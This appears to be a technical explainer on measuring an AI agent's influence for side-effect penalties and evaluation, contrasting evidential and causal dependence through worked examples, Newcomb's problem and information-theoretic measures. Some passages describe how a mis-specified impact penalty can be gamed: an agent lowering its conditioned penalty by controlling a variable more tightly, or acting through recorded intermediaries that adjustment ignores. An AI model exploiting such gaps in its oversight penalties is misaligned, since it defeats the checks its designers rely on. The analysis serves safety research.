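# Causal and evidential dependence in measures of an AI agent's influence

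## What an influence measure does, and two ways an action can be linked to the world

An influence measure, or impact measure, is a rule that assigns a number to how much an agent changes chosen variables in the world. The change can come from a single action, from the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes), or from its presence alone. AI safety researchers study these measures mainly because they want powerful AI systems to do their tasks and leave the rest of the world mostly alone. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what it means for an agent to change something.

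An agent looks out of the window each morning and usually takes an umbrella if it sees rain. Anyone who sees it carrying the umbrella learns a lot about the weather, but taking the umbrella doesn't change the weather. The agent therefore has a large influence over rain if influence is measured by what its action reveals, but none if it is measured by what its action causes.

This error is easy to spot in the umbrella example. It is harder to spot with an AI system, which can have millions of variables, few of them with an obvious interpretation. The person computing the score may have only a formula and a log of past behaviour, so a score containing the error would look like any other.

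### Why anyone measures influence

One use is a penalty on side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worry about goals such as "filter spam in this account". A weak AI would pursue that goal by sorting messages, but a very powerful one could satisfy it by shutting down the internet. A list of forbidden side effects has to grow with the AI's power, so they propose to subtract a general term for impact instead:

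U = u − μR

Here u is an ordinary utility function for the task, R is a penalty that grows with the AI's measured impact, and μ is a scaling factor that sets how heavily impact weighs against the task. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper bound that the AI can nearly reach without much trouble, and they leave R unbounded, because otherwise the AI might accept an enormous impact in exchange for an enormous gain on its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this line of work by extending a penalty on actions that substantially change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.

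R has to compare the world with something, called the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) separates the choice of baseline from the choice of how to measure distance from it, and considers both the starting state and the result of inaction as baselines. Definitions of harm need a baseline too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the causal harm of a decision relative to a baseline decision that had a harmless outcome. For the umbrella agent, a natural baseline is leaving the umbrella at home.

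The other use of an influence measure is in evaluation, to find out what an agent controls without penalizing the agent for it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, treat influence as one dimension of agency. In their example, Mr Jones's decision to turn on the sprinkler affects how green his grass becomes. They add that a language model's influence depends heavily on whether it talks only with its own developers or with millions of users. A narrower question concerns motive. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) defines an "instrumental control incentive" for variables that an agent has both a need and a means to influence. Mr Jones has no such incentive for rain because, although he may well need it, he has no means of producing it.

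The umbrella error causes the agent to be penalized for a harmless act if the influence measure is used as a penalty, and wrongly implies that the agent has power over the weather if the measure is used to describe its control.

### Learning the action and setting the action

Suppose the designer of the umbrella agent keeps a log for 100 days.

| | Rain | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 27 | 7 | 34 |
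| No umbrella | 3 | 63 | 66 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

We treat these frequencies as probabilities and write A for the action and X for the weather. The conditional probability P(X | A=a) is the probability of X after learning that A took the value a. It rained on 27 of the 34 umbrella days, so P(rain | umbrella) is about 0.79. It rained on 3 of the 66 other days, so P(rain | no umbrella) is about 0.05. Because P(X | A=a) varies with a, the weather has an *evidential dependence* on the action.

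If a stranger instead flips a coin each morning, handing the agent the umbrella on heads and hiding it on tails, it still rains on 30 days in 100, with or without the umbrella. P(X | do(A=a)) is the probability of X when something outside the system sets A to a and cuts every influence that normally determines A. *Causal dependence* means that this probability varies with a. Here it equals 0.30 for both values of a, so the rain doesn't causally depend on the umbrella.

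The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) distinguishes observing a variable from intervening on it. When we observe a variable that has arisen in the normal way, its value carries information about its causes and about the other effects of those causes. An intervention overrides the normal causes, so the value no longer carries that information. Randomised drug trials rely on this by assigning the drug with a coin flip, so that education or health insurance no longer affects who gets it.

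An agent's action is not always an intervention. For an agent's act on a variable to behave like do, *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) requires that the agent's own control signal fix the value, independently of the variable's usual causes and random noise. The umbrella agent doesn't meet this condition, because the weather it sees out of the window each morning affects whether it takes an umbrella. A log of an agent's normal behavior therefore mostly contains observations rather than interventions, however active the agent was.

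A designer who wants a single number for the strength of a dependence often reaches for mutual information, which counts how many bits one variable tells about another:

I(A; X) = Σ P(a, x) · log₂ [ P(a, x) / (P(a) · P(x)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of values of A and X. The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the variables were independent. If they are independent, every fraction is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the sum is 0. For the log above, the sum is about 0.46 bits, out of 0.88 bits of initial uncertainty about the weather. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show that the rain causes the umbrella to be carried and not the reverse. If the stranger's coin decides who carries what, the mutual information is zero.

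### Common causes and the order of the variables

A third variable records whether the pavement is wet or dry. A causal graph draws each variable as a point and puts an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. The sensible graph here has one arrow from rain to umbrella and another from rain to pavement, which makes rain a *common cause* of the two. Umbrellas and wet pavements go together in the log, though neither affects the other. Ice cream sales and crime are a familiar example, with hot weather usually suspected as the common cause. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) write in *Causal Inference in Statistics* that common sense tells us intervening on ice cream sales probably won't affect crime, but they warn that other cases are less clear.

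To compute what happens under do(umbrella), we delete the arrow into the umbrella, fix the umbrella's value, and leave everything else unchanged. Rain keeps its old probability, and so does wet pavement. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) works through the extreme case, in which a common cause with probability p fixes the values of two other variables. Observing that the first equals 1 makes it certain that the second does too, but setting the first to 1 leaves the second with probability p of equalling 1. The inequality between these probabilities was already known, and the paper adds a machine-checked proof. If an agent never misjudged the rain and the pavement was wet exactly when it rained, the probability of wet pavement would be 1 after observing the umbrella and 0.30 under do(umbrella).

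All of this presupposes the right graph, and correlations alone don't supply it. Reichenbach's principle, as *A general framework for cyclic and fine-tuned causal models* (2021) states it, is that if two variables are correlated then the first causes the second, the second causes the first, they share a common cause, or some combination of these holds. Observed correlations cannot settle which. With three variables the problem persists. Suppose the log shows that umbrellas and wet pavements are correlated, but that once we know whether it rained, neither tells us anything more about the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three graphs that fit this pattern equally well, which for the umbrella case come out as:

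- umbrella → rain → pavement
- pavement → rain → umbrella
- umbrella ← rain → pavement

In the first graph, the umbrella causes the rain. We can tell this is absurd only because of what we already know about umbrellas. A program given only the probabilities, without the labels, would have no basis for choosing the last graph over the first.

A *causal ordering*, which places each variable after everything that causes it, usually solves the designer's problem. In the correct graph, rain comes first, and the umbrella and the pavement follow in either order. Judea Pearl showed in 1988, in a theorem the encyclopedia reproduces, that the probabilities determine the graph uniquely if only earlier variables can cause later ones, the model leaves out no common cause, and some technical conditions hold. Someone still has to provide the ordering. For an influence measure, the decisive part is which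 variables come before the action, because the action cannot causally change them.

The graph also needs a node for the agent's action, and Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, doubt that it is obvious how to draw one. A sufficiently detailed description of a computer contains transistors but no basic item labelled "the action". The action is even harder to delimit when an agent spreads itself over several machines. Designers can usually draw a workable boundary, but any number computed from the graph depends on that modelling choice.

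### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued over the same distinction in the theory of rational choice for more than fifty years. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought into decision theory in 1969. You face a transparent box holding £1,000 and an opaque box holding either £1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Last night a very reliable predictor forecast your choice, and it put the £1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

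Evidential decision theory rates each act by the outcomes you should expect on learning that you will perform it, so it uses P(outcome | act). *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates that, for someone who is 95% confident in the predictor, the expected value is £950,000 for taking one box and £51,000 for taking both. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one.

Causal decision theory rates acts by what they cause, and one common version uses P(outcome | do(act)). The million is already either in the box or not, and taking both boxes yields £1,000 more in either case, so taking both is the better choice under this theory.

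People who favour taking one box point out that one-boxers nearly always end up rich. People who favour taking two reply that business-class passengers are also richer than those in economy, but buying a business-class ticket won't make anyone wealthy. In their view, one-boxers got rich because the predictor had given them a full box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this unresolved dispute as one between auspicious acts, which are signs of a good outcome, and efficacious acts, which produce one.

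More ordinary cases have the same structure. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on causal models, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days, and she can't tell which. She eats a banana with probability 0.9 on days when she has the deficiency and 0.1 on days when she doesn't, and the probabilities of a migraine are the same. Bananas don't cause migraines, but her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats one and about 0.12 on days when she doesn't. If a banana is worth 1 to her and a migraine costs 20, eating scores about −12 under the evidential theory and abstaining scores −2.4, so she should abstain. If her choice is treated as an intervention, the chance of a migraine is 0.26 either way. Eating then scores −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, so she should eat.

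### Choosing by one rule, measured by another

Newcomb's problem is about how an agent should choose, whereas an influence measure is used, usually by someone other than the agent, to determine how much the agent's action changed some variable. The two questions are easy to confuse because both involve the same pair of probabilities.

The umbrella agent shows that an agent can choose causally while its influence measure is evidential. Suppose staying dry on a wet morning is worth 1, the baseline is leaving the umbrella at home, and μ is 2. The agent chooses causally, so its reason for taking the umbrella is that umbrellas keep rain off. But its designer computes R from the log, as the difference between P(rain | umbrella) and P(rain | no umbrella), which is about 0.75. Carrying the umbrella on a wet morning then scores 1 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.5, and leaving it at home scores 0. The agent therefore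 leaves the umbrella at home and gets soaked, although its choice has no effect on the rain. The agent's way of choosing was sound, but R brought in evidential reasoning. If the designer had computed R with do, it would have been zero and the agent would have stayed dry.

Cheryl's case shows the reverse. If she follows the evidential theory, she gives up bananas because of migraines, but a causal measure still assigns her breakfast no influence on migraines.

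Even when the two decision theories agree about what to choose, the question of how to measure influence remains open. If Cheryl knows that she is intervening when she picks her breakfast, then from her point of view the arrow from potassium to banana is gone, and both theories recommend the same choice. The encyclopedia's entry on causal models mentions this as a possible defence of the evidential theory. But an auditor who works from her diary of ordinary mornings will still find a gap between 0.65 and 0.12, and must still decide whether it counts as influence.

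Armstrong and Levinstein made that decision in a footnote. They use ordinary conditional probability to compare the world given that the AI is on with the world given that it is off. They note that someone interested in causal consequences rather than evidential impact might prefer a different kind of supposition, but they set this aside "for the sake of simplicity". Their choice fixes R, but an AI could maximise the resulting U under either decision theory.

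The same freedom exists in Newcomb's problem itself. The chance that the opaque box is full is 0.95 given one-boxing and 0.05 given two-boxing, so the agent's influence over the box is 0.90 on an evidential measure and zero on a causal one. Someone who thinks one-boxing is rational can still report zero, because the box's contents were settled the night before. A committed two-boxer might report 0.90 if the aim is to measure how far other people's behaviour already depends on what they expect the agent to do.

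## Computing influence by conditioning and by intervening

The designer of the umbrella agent credited it with influence over the weather that it didn't have. Conditioning can also produce the opposite error, a score near zero for an agent with a lot of influence. We call the first error *false credit* and the second *missed control*. We invented the three cases below and kept them small enough to check by hand.

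### Case 1: false credit

A trading agent reads the overnight news Z, which is good (1) or bad (0) with equal chance. It then either logs a purchase in a practice account (A = 1) or logs nothing (A = 0). Nobody else sees the account, and no money changes hands. X is 1 if the share price rises that day. A and X each copy Z with probability 0.9, and they make their copying errors independently. Over 1,000 typical days:

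| News | Agent | Price rises | Price doesn't rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Logs purchase | 405 | 45 |
| Good | Logs nothing | 45 | 5 |
| Bad | Logs purchase | 5 | 45 |
| Bad | Logs nothing | 45 | 405 |

The price rises on 410 of the 500 days with a purchase, so P(X=1 | A=1) = 0.82. It rises on 90 of the other 500, so P(X=1 | A=0) = 0.18. The mutual information between A and X is about 0.32 bits, out of a possible 1 bit.

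If an outsider decides what goes into the practice account, the news is still good on half of all days and the price still follows the news, so the price rises with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. This probability is the same under do(A=1) and do(A=0), so the agent has no influence on the price, and the whole difference of 0.64 came from the news.

### Case 2: missed control

A heating agent looks at the weather W, which is cold (0) or mild (1) with equal chance, and switches a heater on (A = 1) or off (A = 0). The indoor temperature, in convenient units, is T = W + A. The agent tries to compensate for the weather, and in 90% of cases it sets A = 1 − W. Over 100 days:

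| Weather | Heater | Days | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | On | 45 | 1 |
| Cold | Off | 5 | 0 |
| Mild | On | 5 | 2 |
| Mild | Off | 45 | 1 |

In the log, the mean temperature is 1.1 on days with the heater on and 0.9 on days with it off, a difference of 0.2. Forcing the heater on every day gives a mean of 1.5, and forcing it off gives 0.5, so the causal difference is 1. The logged difference understates the heater's effect because the heater mostly runs when it is cold.

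The error grows as the agent gets better at its job. If the agent compensates correctly on a fraction q of days, the difference found by conditioning is 2 − 2q, while the difference found by intervening is always 1. The two agree at q = 0.5, when the agent ignores the weather. At q = 1 the temperature is 1 every day, so no statistical test on A and T alone could find a connection between them. Conditioning can even get the direction of the effect wrong. If the weather counts double, so that T = 2W + A, then at q = 0.9 the house averages 1.2 with the heater on and 1.8 with it off.

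In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) argues that perfect compensation need not be a coincidence, because control systems such as thermostats, cruise control and the regulation of body temperature exist to cancel disturbances. This challenges an assumption of many causal inference methods called "faithfulness", roughly the principle that there is no causation without correlation. The usual defence of faithfulness is that separate effects will almost never cancel exactly. Kennaway simulated a controller that holds a variable P at a fixed target by adjusting its output O against a disturbance D, where P = O + D. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlation between O and P was 0.002, although O acts directly on P. The correlation between O and D was −0.999, although D affects O only through P. Neither more data nor small changes to the parameters would remove the pattern.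 An AI agent that held a market price or an opinion poll at its preferred level would also be a control system, and we should expect its log to show a similar pattern.

### Case 3: control hidden by averaging

A hallway lamp has a switch at each end of the hall and is on when the switches are in different positions. Someone else sets the far switch W by flipping a fair coin, and the agent sets the near switch A without knowing the result. The lamp's state is T = W xor A.

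Under do(A=1) the lamp is on when W = 0, which has probability 0.5. Under do(A=0) it is on when W = 1, also with probability 0.5. So the average effect of intervening is zero. Conditioning also gives zero, because A and T have no common cause here. But the switch does work, because flipping A always flips the lamp for either position of W.

In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) use the same structure to argue that the average causal effect is a poor measure of causal strength. They reason that if an arrow has zero strength, one should be able to delete it from the graph and still account for the data. Without the arrow from A, the graph cannot account for the lamp's behaviour.

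The lamp is also a problem for an explicitly causal definition. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) puts an observed variable inside an agent's "Sphere of Influence" if some intervention on an action changes the variable's probability distribution at a later time. The paper stresses that its formula uses do and not conditional probability, and the definition therefore correctly excludes the share price and includes the heated house, even when the agent compensates perfectly. The paper also treats the definition as equivalent to the existence of a causal path from some action to the variable. The lamp is a counterexample unless a further assumption excludes it, because there is a path from A to the lamp but the lamp's distribution stays at fifty-fifty under every intervention. To catch such cases, a designer has to compute the effect separately for each value of W and then average the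 sizes of the effects.

Comparing means alone can also miss control. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be 0 or 2 when A = 0, and is always 1 when A = 1. Its mean is 1 either way, even though the agent's choice of A determines whether the quantity is uncertain. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, give this as a reason not to use the average causal effect as a measure of control.

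### The adjustment formula

If the log includes the right third variable, a designer can use ordinary probabilities to calculate the result of intervening on the heater without having to do it.

Let P_m stand for probabilities after someone has intervened on A. The derivation that Pearl and colleagues give needs three facts about a variable Z that affects both A and X:

- P_m(z) = P(z), because cutting the arrow from Z to A doesn't change how Z comes about.
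- P_m(x | a, z) = P(x | a, z), because X responds to a and z in the same way whoever chose a.
- P_m(z | a) = P_m(z), because with the arrow gone, A carries no information about Z.

Then:

P(x | do(a)) = P_m(x | a)

= Σ_z P_m(x | a, z) P_m(z | a)

= Σ_z P_m(x | a, z) P_m(z)

= Σ_z P(x | a, z) P(z)

The second line splits the probability up by the values of Z, the third uses the independence of A and Z, and the last replaces the remaining P_m terms with quantities from the log. The result is the *adjustment formula*. Ordinary conditioning differs from it only in the weights:

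P(x | a) = Σ_z P(x | a, z) P(z | a)

Conditioning weights each value of Z by its probability given the action, while intervening weights it by its prior probability. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) distinguishes the two decision theories in the same way. An evidential agent uses P(s | a) for the hidden state s of its environment, and a causal agent uses P(s).

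For the practice account, the price rises with probability 0.9 after good news and 0.1 after bad news, whatever the agent logs. On purchase days the news is good with probability 0.9, so the two calculations are:

- Conditioning: P(X=1 | A=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- Adjustment: P(X=1 | do(A=1)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50

Swapping A=1 for A=0 changes the first answer to 0.18 and leaves the second at 0.50. For the heater, we average temperatures instead of probabilities:

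| | Conditioning | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.1 | 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Heater off | 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 1.0 |

In each product, the temperature for cold weather comes first.

The correction can reverse a conclusion. In a drug example from Pearl and colleagues, 93% of men recover with the drug and 87% without it, compared with 73% and 69% of women, but the pooled data make the drug look harmful. Weighting by the share of men and women among the 700 patients gives recovery rates of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it, an advantage of about 5 points.

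The formula holds when Z contains all the direct causes of A. If the designer can't measure all of them, another set of variables works if it meets the *backdoor criterion*, which requires that none of the variables is an effect of A and that together they block every path between A and X that starts with an arrow into A. The agent must also take action a at least occasionally at every value of Z that occurs, or some of the terms will be missing. Finally, overriding the action must affect X only through the action itself. Pearl and colleagues mention a patient who takes a drug against their religious objections and may respond differently from a willing one. The same problem could arise if an agent notices that someone has overridden its action.

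### Actions the agent never takes

By definition, P(x | a) = P(x, a) / P(a). Suppose the trading agent follows a deterministic policy of always logging a purchase. Then the probability that it logs nothing, P(A=0), is 0, and the probability that the price rises given that it logs nothing is 0/0, which is undefined. A designer therefore can't use conditional probabilities to compare the agent's action with doing nothing.

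The perfect heating agent presents a subtler version of the problem. It uses both heater settings, so P(T | A=1) is well defined. But it never runs the heater in mild weather, so P(T | A=1, W=1), which the adjustment formula needs, is undefined. With a perfect controller, then, both the naive comparison and the standard correction to it fail. Janzing and colleagues point out that observation alone can't show how a mechanism responds to combinations that never occur, even when the correct graph is known. The intervention is still meaningful, and anyone who knows that T = W + A can work out that a mild day with the heater on gives T = 2. But that knowledge has to come from an experiment or a model of the house.

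An agent can run into the same division by zero when it evaluates its own options. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the agent can reason about itself well enough to know which bill it will take, then conditioning on taking the other gives an expected value of 0/0.

The obvious fix is to give every action some small probability. Everitt and colleagues require this of the agent's model of its environment, though they accept that the agent's actual policy is deterministic and so the model doesn't match reality. Soares and Fallenstein think the fix only partly helps. They describe an agent that will take its best action only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. The conditional probability is now defined, but if the agent learned that it had taken the best action, it should conclude that its hardware is compromised, and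 it would pay a large sum to have itself reset. The action therefore looks bad because of what would have caused it. Our heater could have the same problem. If it runs in mild weather only when somebody has left a window open, the log will show lower temperatures than a mild day with the heater on would normally have.

The designer needs randomness that comes from outside and is unconnected to anything else in the system. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, build such a measure for robots. They fix the current state of the world, draw the robot's action uniformly at random, and compute the mutual information between the action and the next state of some object. They prove that any policy giving every action a nonzero probability gives the same answer about whether the robot has control, though not the same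 number of bits. Because the state is fixed before the action varies, the measure gives 1 bit each for the heater and the lamp, and zero for the practice account. The measure rates situations rather than actions, which is a drawback for anyone designing a penalty. A robot arm within reach of an object counts as in control of it even while moving away, since a different action would have touched it.

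### What the cases look like in bits

Simoes and colleagues warn that hidden common causes can mislead anyone who reads mutual information causally, and they include the measure from Seitzer and colleagues in the warning. That seems fair where the recorded state leaves out a common cause and the data come from the agent's ordinary behaviour. They study a replacement, *causal information gain*, which is the uncertainty about the outcome beforehand minus the average uncertainty left after an intervention on the action:

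I_c = H(X) − average of H(X | do(a))

H is entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty in a variable. The gain corrects the result for the practice account, where it is 1 − 1 = 0. But Simoes and colleagues also prove that the gain can be negative, as in our heater example. While the agent is in charge, the temperature is nearly always 1, and its entropy is only 0.57 bits. If someone forces the heater on, the temperature is 1 or 2 with equal chance, so its entropy is 1 bit. The gain is therefore −0.43 bits, because the intervention removes the agent's control, which was keeping the temperature steady. A designer who rounded negative gains up to zero would again miss that control.

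Janzing and colleagues' measure handles all three cases. They cut the arrow from A to the outcome and replace the missing input with a random action drawn with the agent's usual overall frequencies, as if the heater were running on a shuffled copy of its own log. The strength of the arrow is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, in bits) between the original system and the cut one. In the table, the agent is assumed to set the lamp's near switch to each position half the time.

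| | Practice account | Heater, 90% compensation | Heater, perfect compensation | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference by conditioning | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference by intervening | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual information, from the log | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information with Z or W known | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal information gain | 0 | −0.43 | −1 | 0 |
| Strength of the cut arrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

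The fourth row gives the right result for the practice account and the lamp without any interventions, but it fails on the heater for a reason that Janzing and colleagues identify. When the weather nearly determines the action, someone who knows the weather learns almost nothing more from the action, however strongly the action affects the temperature.

Even the arrow-cutting measure depends on how often the agent acts. Suppose an agent opens a dam on one day in a thousand, and the valley floods on exactly those days. The arrow's strength is about 0.011 bits, compared with 1 bit if the agent opened the dam on half of all days. Janzing and colleagues distinguish this factual influence from potential influence, the largest value the measure could reach if the frequency of each action were free to vary. They prefer factual influence, partly because sparse data make the effects of rare actions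 hard to estimate. Potential influence looks like the better choice for a designer worried about rare and disastrous actions.

### What each error does to a penalised agent

Suppose the trading agent is scored by U = u − μR, where μ = 1 and R is the size of the difference between logging a purchase (A = 1) and the baseline (A = 0). Suppose also that logging a purchase is worth 0.5 to the agent's task. If the designers compute R by conditioning, R is 0.64, so logging a purchase scores 0.5 − 0.64 = −0.14. The agent therefore gives up its practice account, just as the umbrella agent left its umbrella at home.

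An evidential agent can show the same restraint without any impact penalty, as Cheryl did in giving up bananas, and this can cost it money when other people know about it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a trading AI that stands to lose $150 million if a scandal breaks at a company it has invested in. A researcher who can predict the AI perfectly learns whether there is a scandal, and asks for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is one and the AI won't. An evidential AI pays because, once it has been asked, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, even though the payment can't affect whether there is one. An evidential impact penalty could let outsiders manipulate an agent in a similar way, since anyone able to correlate harmful events with the agent's useful actions could raise the measured impact of those actions.

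Suppose the designers of the heating agent want the indoor temperature left alone. If they compute R by intervening, switching the heater on scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the agent leaves it off. If they compute R by conditioning, switching it on scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the agent switches it on. Computed by conditioning, R is 1 for an agent that runs the heater at random regardless of the weather, 0.2 for one that compensates correctly on 90% of days, and 0 for one that fixes the temperature completely. Training could therefore make the problem worse. If the designers recompute R from fresh logs as training goes on, the agent can reduce its penalty by controlling the temperature more closely.

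## How the causal ordering of the variables changes the result

The trading agent's practice account got an influence of zero because we knew that the news came first, and that the purchase and the price each responded to it. The log itself doesn't contain that fact. Suppose a second designer receives the same 1,000 days with the columns headed only A, Z and X. Three graphs fit them equally well:

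- *Common cause*, A ← Z → X. The agent and the market both react to the overnight news.
- *Forward chain*, A → Z → X. The agent publishes its purchases, a newswire covers them in a good or bad tone (Z), and the market follows the newswire.
- *Reverse chain*, X → Z → A. X is a price move in overnight trading. The newswire reports it, and the agent logs a purchase in response.

To check the fit, take the 405 days on which A, Z and X are all 1. The common-cause graph gives them a probability of P(Z) × P(A | Z) × P(X | Z) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. The forward chain gives P(A) × P(Z | A) × P(X | Z), and the reverse chain gives P(X) × P(Z | X) × P(A | Z). Both come to the same product, and the other seven combinations match too. The evidential difference is therefore 0.64 whichever graph is true, but the causal difference is not the same:

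| Graph | P(X=1 given do(A=1)) | P(X=1 given do(A=0)) | Causal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Forward chain | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Reverse chain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

No amount of additional data from the same log would distinguish the three graphs, because they predict the same frequencies. The log does rule out some other graphs. For instance, if A and X were independent causes of Z, they would be uncorrelated, and they clearly aren't. But depending on which of the remaining graphs is correct, the agent's influence is either zero or the entire correlation.

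Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, proves that intervening on a variable can change only its *descendants*, the variables reachable from it by following arrows forward. Placing X before A therefore fixes the agent's causal influence on X at zero, whatever the data.

### Adjusting for a variable before or after the action

A designer who adjusts for Z as a precaution gets a difference of zero for all three graphs, because the adjustment formula uses only probabilities from the log. Zero is the correct influence for the common cause and the reverse chain, but the influence in the forward chain is 0.64.

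The derivation of the adjustment formula assumes that intervening on A doesn't change the distribution of Z. This assumption fails in the forward chain, where forcing a purchase raises the chance of good coverage from 0.5 to 0.9. The correct result is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, but adjustment still uses the old weights of 0.5 and gives 0.50. Plain conditioning gives exactly the right answer here, although it was very wrong about the practice account.

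This is why the backdoor criterion excludes effects of the action. The same restriction applies to mutual information conditional on Z. This measure was correctly zero for the practice account, but it would also be zero for the forward chain, where zero would be wrong.

The mistake matters when the number becomes a penalty. With the same payoff and μ as for the practice account, the correct penalty of 0.64 is enough to stop the agent from publishing its purchases. The adjusted penalty is zero, so the agent goes ahead and moves the market. Adjusting for everything in the database sounds thorough, but it lets through any agent that works through recorded intermediaries. (If an action has some effect that bypasses Z, adjusting can leave that direct part standing. A designer may sometimes want the direct part alone, but it isn't the agent's total influence.)

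### Two tests that need only the arrows

Given a graph, two quick checks show which kinds of dependence are possible at all.

An agent's action can causally influence a variable only if there is a *directed path* from the action to the variable, meaning a path that follows every arrow forward.

Two variables can be evidentially dependent, meaning that learning one tells us something about the other, only if they are *d-connected*. When we haven't conditioned on anything, they are d-connected if we can get from one to the other by following arrows in either direction, along a path where no two arrows meet head to head.

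Everitt, Fox and colleagues write in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group that information can travel both ways along an arrow, but influence travels only forward. Rain and wet ground, for instance, are evidence of each other. In their example, the weather affects both the forecast and the grass. Mr Jones reads the forecast and decides whether to run his sprinkler, which also affects the grass. The sprinkler is d-connected to the grass and has a directed path to it, so it passes both the evidential and the causal test. The sprinkler and the weather pass only the evidential test. They are d-connected through the forecast, so a neighbour who sees the sprinkler running can infer that it will probably stay dry. But no directed path leads from the sprinkler to the weather, so Mr Jones has no influence over the weather.

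Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a causal chain, or on a common cause, closes the path through it. Conditioning on a variable where two arrows meet, or on one of its descendants, opens a path that was closed. Filtering a log can open a path this way by accident. Suppose an agent sends a message on a coin flip, a server fails on a separate coin flip, and a monitor raises an alert if either happens. If the team keeps only the days with an alert, three equally common combinations remain: message alone, failure alone, and both. The server failed on half of the remaining days with a message and on all of those without one, so the messages appear to halve the failure rate even though they have no effect on it.

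Both tests can rule out a dependence but can't establish one. The perfect heating agent has a directed path to the temperature, and is therefore d-connected to it, yet there is no dependence in its log. The tests also don't measure how strong a dependence is, and Everitt and colleagues leave the question of how to quantify an agent's degree of influence to future work.

### Splitting the bits by direction

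Most agents act many times, and what they do in one round affects what they see in the next. Let A₁, A₂, … be the actions and X₁, X₂, … the environment's responses, with the action first in each round. Aⁱ stands for all the actions up to round i, and Xⁱ for all the responses. *Directed information* from actions to environment is

I(Aⁿ → Xⁿ) = Σᵢ I(Aⁱ ; Xᵢ | Xⁱ⁻¹)

Each term counts the bits that the actions so far provide about the current response, beyond what earlier responses already provided. Ordinary mutual information between the two whole sequences also lets later actions count as information about earlier responses, which is how reactions get mixed up with effects. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the present definition to the information theorist James Massey in 1990 and the idea to Hans Marko's work on two-way communication in the 1960s. (Marko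 tried it out on the interactions of two monkeys.)

*Transfer entropy* is a close relative with a shorter memory. It looks at a fixed number of past rounds and leaves out the current action:

I(Aᵢ₋ₖ, …, Aᵢ₋₁ ; Xᵢ | Xᵢ₋ₗ, …, Xᵢ₋₁)

Influence over the next k rounds is easier to estimate, but this measure misses effects that take longer or that happen within the same round. Economists' *Granger causality* follows the same principle, in that one series Granger-causes another if its past improves forecasts of the other.

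Massey's conservation law says that mutual information splits exactly into a part running from actions to environment and a part running back:

I(Aⁿ ; Xⁿ) = I(Aⁿ → Xⁿ) + I(Xⁿ⁻¹ → Aⁿ)

To prove this, we write the probability of a whole history as the product over rounds of P(aᵢ | aⁱ⁻¹, xⁱ⁻¹) · P(xᵢ | aⁱ, xⁱ⁻¹). Mutual information is the average logarithm of that product divided by P(aⁿ) · P(xⁿ), and these two factors are also products over rounds, of P(aᵢ | aⁱ⁻¹) and P(xᵢ | xⁱ⁻¹). The logarithm therefore splits into two sums. The forward part comes from the sum that compares the response with and without knowledge of the actions, and the backward part comes from the sum that compares the action with and without knowledge of past responses.

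In another example, the agent only copies a fair coin. The coin lands in round 1 (X₁), and the agent shows the same side in round 2 (A₂). A₁ and X₂ are constants. The mutual information between the A and X variables is 1 bit. The forward part is I(A₁ ; X₁) + I(A₁, A₂ ; X₂ | X₁). The first term is zero because A₁ is constant, and the second is zero because X₂ is constant. The backward part is I(X₁ ; A₂ | A₁) = 1 bit, so all of the mutual information is in the direction from coin to agent.

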